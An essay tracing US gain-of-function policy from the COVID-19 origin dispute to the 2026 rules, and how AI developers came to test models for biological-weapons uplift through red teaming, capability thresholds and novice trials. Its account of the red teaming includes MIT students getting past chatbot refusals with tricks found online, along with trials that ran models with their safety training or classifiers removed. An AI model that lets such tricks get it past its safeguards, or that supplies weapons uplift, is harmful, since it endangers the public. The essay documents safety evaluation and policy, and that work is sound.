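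In March 2023 Republicans and Democrats still agreed that intelligence on the virus's origin should be declassified, and both chambers of Congress voted for it without opposition. But in December 2024 the Republican majority on a House subcommittee concluded that the virus had probably leaked from a laboratory, while the Democrats on it said the inquiry had not found the origin. In April 2025 the White House replaced the government's COVID-19 information site with *Lab Leak*, which presented a leak as the pandemic's "true origins".

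The accusations grew more serious in 2026. In May a CIA officer, James Erdman, told a Senate committee that Fauci had helped shape the intelligence assessment in favor of a natural origin, according to the Washington Examiner's *CIA whistleblower accuses Fauci of misleading intelligence community on COVID-19 origins* (2026). In June Tulsi Gabbard, the departing director of national intelligence, released nearly 400 pages of records under the title *Fauci Funded Wuhan Lab Research That Sparked COVID* (ODNI, 2026). She accused Fauci of manipulating the assessments and lying to Congress. DiResta (2026), in *Tulsi Gabbard’s Fauci Files Don’t Prove What She Says They Prove*, called the release a case study in politicizing intelligence.

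The most interesting newly declassified document was a May 2020 assessment by Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a federal research center. *Newly declassified 2020 intelligence assessment found Wuhan lab's conditions were ripe*, from the campaign group US Right to Know, emphasized Livermore's conclusion that the Wuhan institute had all the conditions necessary for an accidental release of a modified coronavirus. But the assessment gave laboratory and natural origins equal weight, according to The Statesman's *Tulsi Gabbard releases declassified COVID-19 files alleging Fauci shaped virus-origin assessments*, which also reported that American agencies remained divided. The document shows that government scientists took the possibility of a leak seriously early on, but it does not show that a leak occurred.

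Paul, by then chairman of the Senate's homeland security committee, subpoenaed Fauci to appear on July 29. On his lawyers' advice, Fauci invoked his constitutional right not to answer, as Michigan Public (2026) reported. He did so more than 100 times, according to HealthDay (2026), and Paul said he would seek a vote to hold him in contempt. Fauci's refusal to answer is not evidence about the virus's origin. More than 155 scientists, doctors and public health advocates signed a letter defending his work.

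### The 2024 policy

The government's biosecurity advisory board, the NSABB, started discussing new rules in January 2020, before the origin became a public dispute, and then put the work aside to deal with the pandemic. Zimmer and Mueller (2023) reported in The New York Times that the board's January 2023 proposals grew out of a decade of argument over gain-of-function research. COVID-19 added one argument, which was that the existing review policy, P3CO, concentrated on highly lethal pathogens, while a much milder one had just caused a catastrophe.

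The White House's new policy, published on May 6, 2024, covered a wider set of altered pathogens, including some that would cause only moderate disease, and combined their review with the rules for other dual-use research. Concerns about American-funded work in Wuhan also influenced the policy, according to the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024), a copy of a *Science* article. Officials had narrowed an earlier proposal that had alarmed many scientists.

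Lipsitch gave the result an A minus, according to Zimmer and Mueller (2024). He found it clearer than the old guidance but regretted that the public would not get detailed information about risky projects. His complaint was reasonable, since the scientists proposing an experiment and the agency that would fund it both have an interest in seeing it approved, and outsiders cannot check their reasoning if it stays secret.

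Institutions had a year to prepare. NIH (2025) planned to apply the policy to its grants from May 6, 2025. On May 5, President Trump signed an executive order to replace it.

### The ban on "dangerous" research

The order stopped federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in countries of concern, such as China, and in other countries without adequate oversight. It suspended such research elsewhere until a new policy was ready. Officials had 120 days to write the policy but took more than 14 months. Meanwhile, NIH told its grant holders to identify affected projects. It paused 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese article on the controversy. Tuberculosis kills more than a million people a year, but it spreads slowly and doctors can usually cure it, so it is an unlikely source of a sudden pandemic.

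The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, is dated July 20, 2026, and supersedes the 2024 policy and P3CO. It lists seven results, including making an agent more harmful or transmissible, helping it evade immunity or treatment, changing which hosts it infects, and recreating an extinct agent. Federal agencies may not fund work that aims at one of these results, or has a substantial risk of producing one, if the work could also seriously harm society.

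| | P3CO (2017) | 2024 policy | 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work covered | Altered pathogens likely to spread widely and cause severe disease | More kinds of altered pathogen, plus dual-use research on listed agents | Any biological agent, if one of seven results could seriously harm society |
| Most dangerous work | Could go ahead after review | Could go ahead after review | No federal funding |
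| Main reviewers | Funding department | Research institution and funding agency | A single independent board, after review by the institution |

Scientists whose work might produce one of the seven results must send the new board a plan for avoiding it, and the board should normally answer within 90 days. The board may also audit up to a quarter of the statements in which scientists declare that their work poses no such risk. A researcher who unexpectedly produces a banned result must stop and report it within 24 hours. A researcher or institution that fails to recognize or report one can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years. Purely computational work is mostly exempt, but Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reported that officials will monitor the use of AI in biology.

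By late November 2026 the ban was in force, but much of the system for applying it was not yet in place. The policy gives agencies 120 days to issue instructions in one passage and 180 in another, so the deadline was either November 17, 2026 or January 16, 2027. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of regulatory changes, included no NIH instructions for the policy and noted that paused projects would stay paused until NIH issued them.

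### The objections and the government's reply

The American Society for Microbiology warned that the policy would make it harder to respond to outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, wanted the country to invest in safer facilities and training instead of banning research, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. To test a vaccine, for example, scientists may first have to adapt a human virus to infect mice, which changes its host range. The ban applies only if the change could also cause serious harm, but scientists have to predict how a reviewer will judge that.

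*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, a page from the federal preparedness agency ASPR, answers that the policy leaves basic research and medical countermeasures alone and replaces several subjective rules with "a single, clear standard". The first claim has some support in the policy, which tells reviewers to weigh the benefits of work on countermeasures against its possible harm. But a test that depends on this weighing is not very clear. Lipsitch, who had wanted stricter controls for more than a decade, said the policy could be anywhere "from too permissive to too restrictive", according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*.

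Replacing the older list of pathogens with a rule based on consequences made the policy somewhat vaguer. The new rule can cover an unknown virus, as the COVID-19 virus was before 2020, but it gives less guidance about familiar ones. With this uncertainty, scientists may lose five years of funding if they report too little, but only a few months to a review if they report too much. Cautious researchers will therefore send the board many harmless projects or choose other subjects. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins thought the policy was meant to discourage infectious disease research. Its wording does not prove that, but it will probably have that effect unless the board publishes clear examples soon.

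### Oversight without an answer

The case for better oversight does not depend on whether COVID-19 came from a laboratory in Wuhan. SARS escaped from a Beijing laboratory in 2004, and the CDC shipped live H5N1 by mistake in 2014. Someone who gives a laboratory origin only a 10 percent chance should still attribute a tenth of WHO's estimate of excess deaths, or 2.2 million expected deaths, to research accidents. At 90 percent, that figure is nine times larger. Fouchier and his critics differed by much more than that over the risk of the ferret studies, and better accident data would narrow their disagreement more than settling the origin of one pandemic would.

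Laboratory accidents would remain a risk even if the virus were proven to have a natural origin. If it did leak from a laboratory, gain-of-function research was not necessarily to blame, because a scientist might have caught an unaltered virus. The Beijing infections and the CDC's mistakes did not involve enhanced pathogens, so a ban on enhancement would not have prevented them.

The origin matters more for decisions about wildlife research. Searching for new viruses in wild animals might help identify the next threat if COVID-19 came from the animal trade, but it is part of the danger if a researcher caught the virus from a bat or a stored sample. In October 2026 NIH revived a research network on emerging diseases but barred it from such searches. Researchers said the ban conflicted with the network's purpose, according to SEJ's *NIH Revives Network To Study Emerging Diseases, But With New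 Restrictions* (2026).

A less prominent proposal deals more directly with ordinary accidents. In August 2026 NIH published a draft biosafety policy to replace guidelines that date from the 1970s and cover recombinant or synthetic genetic material. The new rules would also cover unmodified agents that cause human disease (NIH, 2026). Institutions would have to report every confirmed or possible laboratory infection, any release that might endanger the community, and any incident at the two highest biosafety levels. These reports could begin to supply the missing accident data. The public comment period closed on October 19, and NIH had not adopted the policy by late November.

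Both measures depend on federal money. The 2026 policy requires institutions that receive federal life sciences funding to report risky work that others fund, but it only encourages laboratories without such funding to follow similar procedures. Extending the ban to all American research would take an act of Congress, which would still not apply to Chinese-funded research in Wuhan.

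## 2022 to 2023: AI developers take up biological risk

Laboratory rules do little about dangerous work that requires only a computer. Sean Ekins and Fabio Urbina used AI to look for new drugs at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small company in North Carolina. They had never considered how anyone might misuse their methods until Spiez Laboratory, the Swiss government's institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, invited the company to speak on the subject.

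Urbina and Ekins's program proposed new molecules and scored them, with a penalty for any that looked poisonous. For a talk, they had it reward toxicity instead. In less than six hours, a 2015 Mac produced 40,000 molecules that met their threshold, according to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*. These included the nerve agent VX, although nobody had given the program its structure, and new molecules that scored as even more toxic. Urbina, Ekins and two colleagues published the result in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in March 2022.

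The scores were only predictions, since the team decided not to make or test any of the chemicals. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons programs at George Mason University, told Scientific American that what looks possible in theory has often proved impossible in practice. Many poisonous chemicals are also already known, so 40,000 more are of little use to someone who cannot make one.

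The result alarmed biosecurity experts, although it was not evidence about pandemics, since nerve agents do not spread from person to person. They were alarmed partly because chemistry and biology increasingly overlap. Spiez had been holding conferences on that overlap since 2014, according to *Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective*. Scientists were building similar software to design proteins, and someone might be able to reverse its purpose just as easily. The experts also had to consider how many other developers had never thought about misuse.

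Security officials took notice, and Ekins, in *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*, lists a White House briefing in March 2022, a talk to the Australia Group (which coordinates export controls on weapons materials), and a call from the FBI. He was also invited to a seminar on global catastrophic biological risks. The authors had left out sensitive details, and the journal's editor and reviewers removed more, but Ekins later questioned whether the paper should have been published.

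### Weapons experts test GPT-4

The drug software was a tool for specialists, but anyone could use ChatGPT, the chatbot OpenAI released in November 2022. *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023) therefore treats the risks of language models separately from those of biological design tools. The main fear about language models was that they would give many more people access to existing knowledge.

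OpenAI had begun recruiting outside testers in August 2022 for its next model, GPT-4, which it released in March 2023. More than 50 experts took part in this "red teaming", in which people try to make a system misbehave so that its developer can fix the problem. Each spent 10 to 40 hours on it, and most of those interviewed earned about $100 an hour (Murgia, 2023, *OpenAI's red team*). That makes roughly 500 to 2,000 hours in total, but many testers worked on problems unrelated to biological risk, such as prejudice and plagiarism.

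OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* describes tests of the model on nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical weapons threats. Testers put the same questions to GPT-4 and to ordinary search engines. Using GPT-4 shortened the research, in some cases by several hours, without making it less accurate. OpenAI thought the main risk was that the model could find obscure public information and explain it to someone without scientific training. But many answers were too vague or impractical to use, and longer ones were more likely to contain mistakes. An attacker would still need materials and equipment.

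Public accounts of the testing varied. OpenAI reported that testers could not get GPT-4 to engineer new biochemical substances, but Andrew White, a chemical engineer at the University of Rochester, told Murgia that he had used it to suggest a new nerve agent. White had connected the model to scientific papers and a directory of chemical manufacturers, which may explain some of the difference. Lauren Kahn of the Council on Foreign Relations, who tested a version without the usual safety training for about ten hours, told Gaulkin (2023) of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that she "didn't think it was that scary."

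Kahn studied military uses of AI, so her reaction is weak evidence about biology. OpenAI had recruited specialists in biological risk, but none were among the 14 testers Murgia named. Yong-Bee Lim of the Council on Strategic Risks, a Washington research institute, noted from OpenAI's account that the model did not seem to help with the scientific steps after obtaining materials. John Burden, of the Cambridge institute that studies existential risk, doubted that research was an attacker's biggest obstacle. Both men were making the old argument about tacit knowledge.

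The tests established biological weapons as a risk AI companies should check for before a release. OpenAI later tested whether images from DALL-E 3, its image generator, could help someone develop or obtain such weapons.

### A statement and a classroom exercise

On May 30, 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research and advocacy group, published a one-sentence statement on the risk of human extinction from AI. The statement called reducing that risk "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023) reported that more than 350 people had signed. The signers included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei, a former OpenAI researcher who ran the rival company Anthropic, but none of Meta's leaders.

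The signers compared the risk from AI to pandemics but did not claim that AI would cause one. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, who had tested GPT-4, said in the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) that the public had not been thinking about pandemics before COVID-19, and that it was not too early to set up institutions for AI. He was arguing for preparing early for any rare disaster, and gave no reason to think that a chatbot could help someone make a virus.

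*Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023) describes an exercise in a class at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Three groups of three or four people without scientific training had an hour to find out whether chatbots, including GPT-4, would help a non-expert cause a pandemic. The paper's last author, Kevin Esvelt, had estimated in 2022 that 30,000 people had the skills to make a virus.

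The chatbots named four viruses that specialists already considered among the most threatening. They also described in general terms how scientists obtain such viruses, directed the students to published methods and pointed out gaps in synthesis screening. They refused some requests, but two groups got around the refusals with tricks they had found online, and the third group received no refusals.

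Soice and colleagues concluded that language models would make pandemic agents widely accessible as soon as scientists had credibly identified them, even to people with little or no laboratory training. The exercise cannot support so broad a conclusion. It did not test tacit knowledge, because no student entered a laboratory, and Soice and colleagues said that chatbots could not yet reliably guide a novice through the whole process. They thought that smallpox, one of the four viruses, would certainly cause a pandemic if released, but non-scientists could not make it, and the chatbots had overlooked an important obstacle to making it. Soice and colleagues thought the more accessible viruses were unlikely to cause a pandemic even if released deliberately.

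The exercise also could not measure uplift, because it had no comparison group of students attempting the same task with only a search engine. If such a group had found the same four viruses and the same papers in an hour, the chatbots would have added little except convenience. The students with chatbots could also use search engines on their own devices, and they had already heard experts talk about deliberate pandemics. Soice and colleagues acknowledged that this was a qualitative classroom exercise without detailed records, but thought the results worrying enough to publish. Researchers later ran proper comparisons, and *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports large gains for novices on computer-based work.

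Soice and colleagues wanted independent specialists to test every model larger than GPT-3, a 2020 model, before its release. They also suggested that developers remove the most dangerous papers from their training data. They thought this would exclude less than 1 percent of the papers in PubMed, the main index of biomedical research, though the resulting models would be less useful to virologists. Their third proposal, screening all DNA orders, is the easiest to defend because it would also stop an attacker who had learned everything from a library.

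### Anthropic's tests and Amodei's forecast

Anthropic had meanwhile been running a longer private test, in which biosecurity experts spent more than 150 hours over six months questioning a version of its model without the public product's monitoring. Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023) reported that the best models sometimes produced accurate, detailed knowledge at an expert's level. This was infrequent in most of the areas studied, but larger models did better. Anthropic thought that a model without safeguards could speed up an attacker's work and enable some otherwise impossible tasks. It called both effects "likely small today, but growing relatively fast".

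The experts looked for more than isolated alarming answers because someone trying to cause harm usually has to combine many correct pieces of information. An unreliable model is therefore much less useful to them, but moderate improvements in reliability can matter a great deal. Suppose a task has ten steps and the user cannot spot mistakes. A model that gets each step right 80 percent of the time will get all ten right about 11 percent of the time. At 95 percent per step, it will succeed about 60 percent of the time. Real projects are messier, and a chatbot cannot do the laboratory work, but the example shows why models' poor performance in 2023 was only partly reassuring.

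Anthropic kept the details secret for safety reasons, so outsiders could not check its conclusions. It briefed American officials, who, according to Amodei, found the results disquieting. Anthropic also said it would be very important to test repeatedly in future how much more a model sped people up than a search engine did. Its published conclusions about speed therefore depended largely on the judgment of the experts and the company.

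On July 25, 2023, Amodei presented these findings to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D.* (2023), he wrote that some steps toward a biological weapon require knowledge that is not in textbooks or on Google, and that AI could supply part of it "incompletely and unreliably". Extrapolating from this, he saw a substantial risk that within two to three years (by mid-2025 to mid-2026), AI would be able to supply all the missing pieces unless developers added suitable safeguards. Far more people would then have the technical ability to carry out a large attack.

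News reports tended to leave out the conditions in Amodei's prediction. He predicted a substantial risk from models without safeguards. He did not predict that an attack would happen, so the absence of one by mid-2026 would not prove him wrong. Even if a model could answer every question, that would not prove that a novice could build a weapon.

Amodei based the forecast on the growth of computing. Developers were using two to five times as many chips each year, chip speed was doubling every one to two years, and the efficiency of training methods was doubling every year. Together, these rates multiply to about 6 to 20 times a year, or between 30 and 8,000 times over the forecast period. Such growth is a good reason to expect much better models, but not a particular skill by a particular date. Amodei made a similar point that November, when he said it was very difficult to predict when AI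 would acquire specific skills, including the ability to construct biological weapons.

Senators of both parties were alarmed, according to TRT World's *US senators alarmed over bioweapons risk by AI* (2023). Amodei asked them to require safety tests for all new models and to put national security risks first. He also wanted tighter control of advanced chips and more money for research on testing. He warned that strict standards might slow AI development substantially, but said this might be necessary.

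### The July 2023 commitments

Four days before the hearing, the White House had announced voluntary commitments from seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They agreed to have their own staff and outside experts test new models before release. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* named biosecurity and cybersecurity among the most significant sources of AI risk. In the full text, which OpenAI's *Moving AI governance forward* reproduces, the list of subjects for testing begins with biological, chemical and radiological risks and ends with bias and discrimination.

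The companies also promised to publish their safety tests, share information about dangerous abilities and protect unreleased models from theft. The commitments covered only models more powerful than any then available, so they did not apply to GPT-4. They set no standard for models to meet and no penalty for companies that broke their promises. A September version, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), asked companies to give attention to these risks "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case", which left them more discretion.

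GovAI's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* said it was unclear whether the commitments would lead to regulation or hinder it. But they made biological risk a shared concern for the industry. Until then, each company had decided for itself whether to test for it.

### How a capability threshold works

On September 19, 2023, Anthropic adopted a policy based on capability thresholds, which are levels of AI ability at which a developer has said it will add safeguards. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that tested AI models, had suggested the general approach. Amodei devised Anthropic's version, a set of AI safety levels (ASLs) loosely modeled on the biosafety levels that American laboratories had used since the 1970s.

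Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) sets out the levels:

| Level | What the model can do | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| ASL-1 | Clearly nothing catastrophic, such as a program that only plays chess | None |
| ASL-2 | Gives some weapons information, but too unreliably to be useful in practice | Refusal training, usage rules, basic security |
| ASL-3 | Substantially raises the risk of catastrophic misuse, or shows early signs of operating on its own | Security against theft by non-state attackers, strong protection against misuse, intensive expert testing |
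| ASL-4 | Left for Anthropic to define before it trained an ASL-3 model | Left for later |

Anthropic placed its model Claude 2 at ASL-2. The company defined a catastrophe as large-scale harm, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, that an AI model directly caused and that would not have happened without it.

Anthropic would test a model for warning signs at intervals during training. If the model came close to ASL-3, the company would need the matching security before training it further and the matching protection against misuse before releasing it. Anthropic promised to pause training or delay release if the safeguards were not ready. This let the company keep developing AI without first settling how soon the danger would arrive. Amodei called this an "if-then structure" in his prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit, held in Britain that November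 (Amodei, 2023).

Deciding whether a model has crossed the threshold is much harder. For misuse, Anthropic's threshold was based on uplift, the help a model gives beyond tools such as search engines and textbooks. If 2 in 100 novices could complete a dangerous task with a search engine and 4 in 100 could do it with a model, the model would have doubled the number of successful novices, but 96 would still have failed. The policy's word "substantially" is too vague to determine whether that increase would cross the threshold, and a small trial could easily miss the difference. Anthropic admitted that such tests were fundamentally difficult and that experts disagreed about which threats to test for.

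It also excluded other companies' language models from the comparison. Otherwise, one careless release would have made every later model look harmless and given each developer an excuse to lower its standards.

The biosafety analogy has limits. A laboratory usually knows which pathogen it will handle and can choose its precautions in advance, but a developer may discover what a model can do only after training it. Anthropic noted that the highest biosafety levels cover pathogens that already exist, while its own higher levels described systems that nobody had built. The company also wrote its own rules and decided whether it had met them. Its board had adopted the policy, and a panel with no financial stake in Anthropic oversaw the board, but no government agency could enforce the policy.

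OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 (OpenAI, *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks*, 2025). Under the framework, OpenAI rated models as low, medium, high or critical risk in four areas: cybersecurity, persuasion, the ability to act independently, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats. A model would be rated high for CBRN risk if it enabled someone with basic training in a relevant field to create such a threat, or an expert to develop a new kind. OpenAI would release a model only if its risk with safeguards was medium or lower, and would continue developing it only if that risk was high or lower.

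Both frameworks allowed a company to release a very capable model if its safeguards were good enough. The decision therefore depended on uncertain measurements of what the model could do and how well the safeguards worked. Amodei said that an ASL-3 model must never give users information that increased the risk of such weapons, even when world experts tried to extract it, and that meeting this standard would take research breakthroughs.

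### Why biology came first

Biology was one of several dangers on these lists, but it received early and unusually close attention. Anthropic called biological weapons its "first area of effort" and planned to work on the other threats in the near future. The reason it gave most prominently was that the danger was both severe and near. Bloomberg News reported in *Anthropic’s Amodei Warns US Senators of AI-Powered Weapons* (2023) that Amodei told senators the risks of the next few years had the most "alarming combination of imminence and severity". He was especially worried about biology. Ranking the threats this way is sensible if AI can help with biological weapons, because a contagious agent can kill people far from where it was released, but the evidence that AI could help was still thin in 2023.

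The best evidence that companies chose biology partly because they could start working on it comes from Anthropic and Amodei. Anthropic said that national security agencies already had many experts who could describe biological threats and design tests, and that governments were familiar with the subject. No comparable profession existed for AI that deceives its developers or escapes their control. Anthropic described its biology work as a test project whose methods might later help with those problems. Amodei likewise told the Senate that nearer risks could serve as practice for more distant ones.

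Shared networks probably also helped draw AI developers' attention to biological risk, though the evidence is less direct. Researchers and funders had treated AI and engineered pandemics as related risks for more than a decade, and one of the largest of the funders had supported OpenAI. OpenAI acknowledged that its way of finding testers probably favored risks that were "top of mind in academic communities and at AI firms", but it did not say that this was why it tested for biological weapons. These contacts could have drawn a company's attention to a real danger or an exaggerated one.

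Hendrycks used COVID-19 as a comparison to argue for early action on AI, and Soice and colleagues pointed out that the virus had killed more people than a nuclear explosion in a major city would. Amodei's written testimony did not mention COVID-19, nor did the findings Anthropic published the next day. The pandemic probably made audiences more receptive, but these documents do not show that it determined what the companies tested.

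Critics suspected commercial motives behind the companies' safety promises. In April 2025 OpenAI said it might relax its safeguards if a competitor released a high-risk model without similar protection. The AI researcher Gary Marcus told Fortune (2025) that competitive pressure, not safety, governed the company's decisions. Such pressure is a serious objection to voluntary frameworks, but it explains why a company might weaken its promises better than why it would choose to focus on biology. That focus had political advantages, since biological risk worried both parties in Congress and gave companies common ground with governments. Anthropic openly cited this common ground as an advantage. But it is hard to explain the focus by convenience alone, because Amodei also asked for mandatory tests that might delay his own products.

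## 2024 to 2026: testing whether AI raises the risk

By the end of 2023, AI companies had promised to act if a model gave people substantial help with biological weapons, but hardly anyone had measured such help. The first two large studies to compare people working with and without AI appeared in January 2024.

### Two studies of written plans

For *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, a report from the research organization RAND, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) had teams of three people plan a biological attack while playing the role of attackers. Three teams worked on each of four scenarios. One team used only the internet, and the other two also had a chatbot, a different one for each team. Experts scored the plans for biological and operational feasibility. On average, there was no statistically significant difference between the scores of plans made with and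 without chatbots. Every plan was rated between "untenable" and "problematic", according to *RAND report finds no effect of current LLMs on viability of bioterrorism*, a summary posted on an online forum.

Besides three teams with different backgrounds, the study had only twelve teams. Only four of the twelve worked without a chatbot, so one unusually good or bad team could have changed the average. The chatbots were also public versions that sometimes refused to answer. RAND nevertheless concluded that language models do not increase the risk of a biological attack by a nonstate group. Walsh (2024) wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that this might be an overstatement, because the study had looked only at people's ability to write a plan.

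OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a study of 100 people. Half had biology doctorates and laboratory experience, and half were students who had taken at least one university biology course. OpenAI randomly assigned the people in each group to use either the internet alone or the internet and GPT-4. Everyone wrote answers to five tasks covering the stages of an attack, from the first idea to the release. The graders did not know who had used GPT-4.

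GPT-4 raised the experts' average accuracy score by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25. Average completeness scores rose by 0.82 for experts and 0.41 for students. None of these differences was statistically significant, and GPT-4 saved no time. OpenAI described the result as at most a mild uplift and too small to be conclusive.

The study cannot show whether experts benefit more from AI than students do, because the experts had a special version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions. Their larger gain may have come from that version rather than from their training. With about 25 people in each group, the study could detect only very large effects. OpenAI also found that participants could locate detailed information about dangerous agents online more easily than it had expected. This easy access leaves less for a chatbot to add, but it is itself a concern.

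The two studies counted against the idea that the chatbots of the time could turn an ordinary person into a competent attacker, and many people took them as evidence that the fears of 2023 were exaggerated. But the studies could not rule out a moderate effect, and developers replaced the tested models within about a year.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

In April 2025, researchers led by SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, published the Virology Capabilities Test, which tests AI models on their own with questions about what to do when a laboratory experiment goes wrong. Virologists usually learn this from colleagues and their own failures. The questions leave out explicitly hazardous material, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes a more recent AI model.

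Each question lists several statements, and the test-taker must identify all the correct ones. A random guess on a question with six statements has a 1 in 64 chance of being right. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reports that virologists got 22.1 percent of questions in their own specialties right, while the best model, OpenAI's o3, got 43.8 percent. The model outscored 94 percent of the virologists. The virologists had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use any resource except AI and their colleagues, according to *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*.

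o3's performance was a change from 2023, when testers found that GPT-4's answers on weapons were often too vague to use. It also weakened the argument that a chatbot can only repeat textbooks. But o3 was still wrong more than half the time, and a beginner may spend a week acting on the kind of wrong answer that a virologist would often notice.

Developers still used the test in November 2026. The *Beam Model Technical Report* places Beam among the highest-scoring models, though only on the 107 of 279 questions that do not require looking at an image. Once models score well above the experts, a further increase shows little about how much more dangerous a model has become.

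### The first stronger safeguards

On May 22, 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and for the first time applied ASL-3 protections, the stronger set in its safety policy. These included classifiers, programs that check questions and answers in real time and block a narrow range of dangerous content.

Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) reports that within a year Claude went from below the expert score on the virology test to well above it. The company also gave people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only the internet, and others also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Biodefense experts gave much higher marks to the plans written with Claude Opus 4 and found far fewer errors that would have ruined the attempt.

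This was the opposite of RAND's result. Anthropic attributed the difference to better models, which is probably the main reason, but the chatbots RAND's teams used had also sometimes refused to help, so the two studies did not measure quite the same thing.

Anthropic said it could no longer confidently rule out that Opus 4 would help people with a basic scientific education make such weapons. It did not say that the model had crossed the threshold. In practice, a model now needed evidence of safety to avoid the stronger protections. This is a reasonable way to treat a danger that nobody can measure well, but it means that the decision to apply ASL-3 protections is weak evidence that the danger was real.

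OpenAI made a similar decision on July 17, 2025, when it released ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. OpenAI treated the product as "High" in biological capability and added monitoring and blocking, while acknowledging that it had no definitive evidence that the product could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

### Novices in a laboratory

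All this evidence came from people or models producing text. Laboratory trials were rare and small. *AI Could Pose Pandemic-Scale Biosecurity Risks* (Pannu, Gebauer and colleagues, 2024) describes how Los Alamos National Laboratory began testing in July 2024 whether GPT-4o could help people with standard tasks such as keeping cells alive. Anthropic ran a trial with eight people that year and saw no benefit from Claude. The company was surprised that everyone did well on the basic procedures, including those who had only the internet.

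The first large trial ran from June to August 2025. Active Site, a research organization in Cambridge, Massachusetts, recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes five tasks that together imitate building a virus from its genetic sequence: measuring small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring genetic material. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions to learn them and no human teacher.

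Researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the models' safety classifiers switched off. The models included Claude Opus 4, for which Anthropic had activated ASL-3. Staff judged the results without knowing which group each sample came from. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, provided part of the funding and advised on the design but did not control it.

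The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus:

| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Designers' planning assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Forecast by experts and skilled forecasters | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Actual result | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) |

The group without AI did slightly better than the group with it, by a margin that could easily be chance. The forecasters had expected AI to more than double the success rate. The work was also harder for everyone than the designers had assumed.

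Because only nine people succeeded, the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. Hong and colleagues calculated that if AI had doubled the odds of success, they would have had only a 36 percent chance of finding a significant difference. The other measurements suggest a small benefit. In the AI group, 68.8 percent of people succeeded at growing cells, against 55.3 percent in the other group, and they did so about six days sooner. For 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, the share of people who reached the step was higher in the AI group.

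After seeing the results, the team combined the tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI makes a novice 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a moderate hindrance) to 2.62. A tenfold effect from the models of mid-2025 is therefore very unlikely, but a doubling remains plausible. The estimate applies to novices with a fully equipped laboratory and is weak evidence about later models.

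### Why the test scores and the laboratory results differ

Novices do much better on computer-based biology problems when they have AI. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, a study by researchers at Scale AI, SecureBio and elsewhere, tested 57 people with little biology experience on eight sets of problems, including the virology test. They had up to 13 hours for the longest ones. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, with a plausible range of 2.6 to 6.9. Novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four tests for which the researchers had expert scores.

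This is consistent with the Active Site trial. Virologists write test questions in the correct terms and include the relevant facts. A beginner looking at a dish of dying cells has to work out which facts matter, describe them, and judge whether the answer makes sense. In the trial, models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. The AI group asked for its first supplies sooner but was no more likely to ask for the right ones.

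People also use the models badly. In the computer study, AI models working alone often outscored the novices using them, so the novices must have ignored or spoiled some good answers. In the laboratory study, 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded a photograph, although the models could interpret images. But people who used AI more did not grow cells more successfully, so encouraging more use might not have helped.

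Some skills are easier to learn by watching than by reading, and both groups in the trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource. As the trial went on, participants with AI came to see AI as less helpful, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

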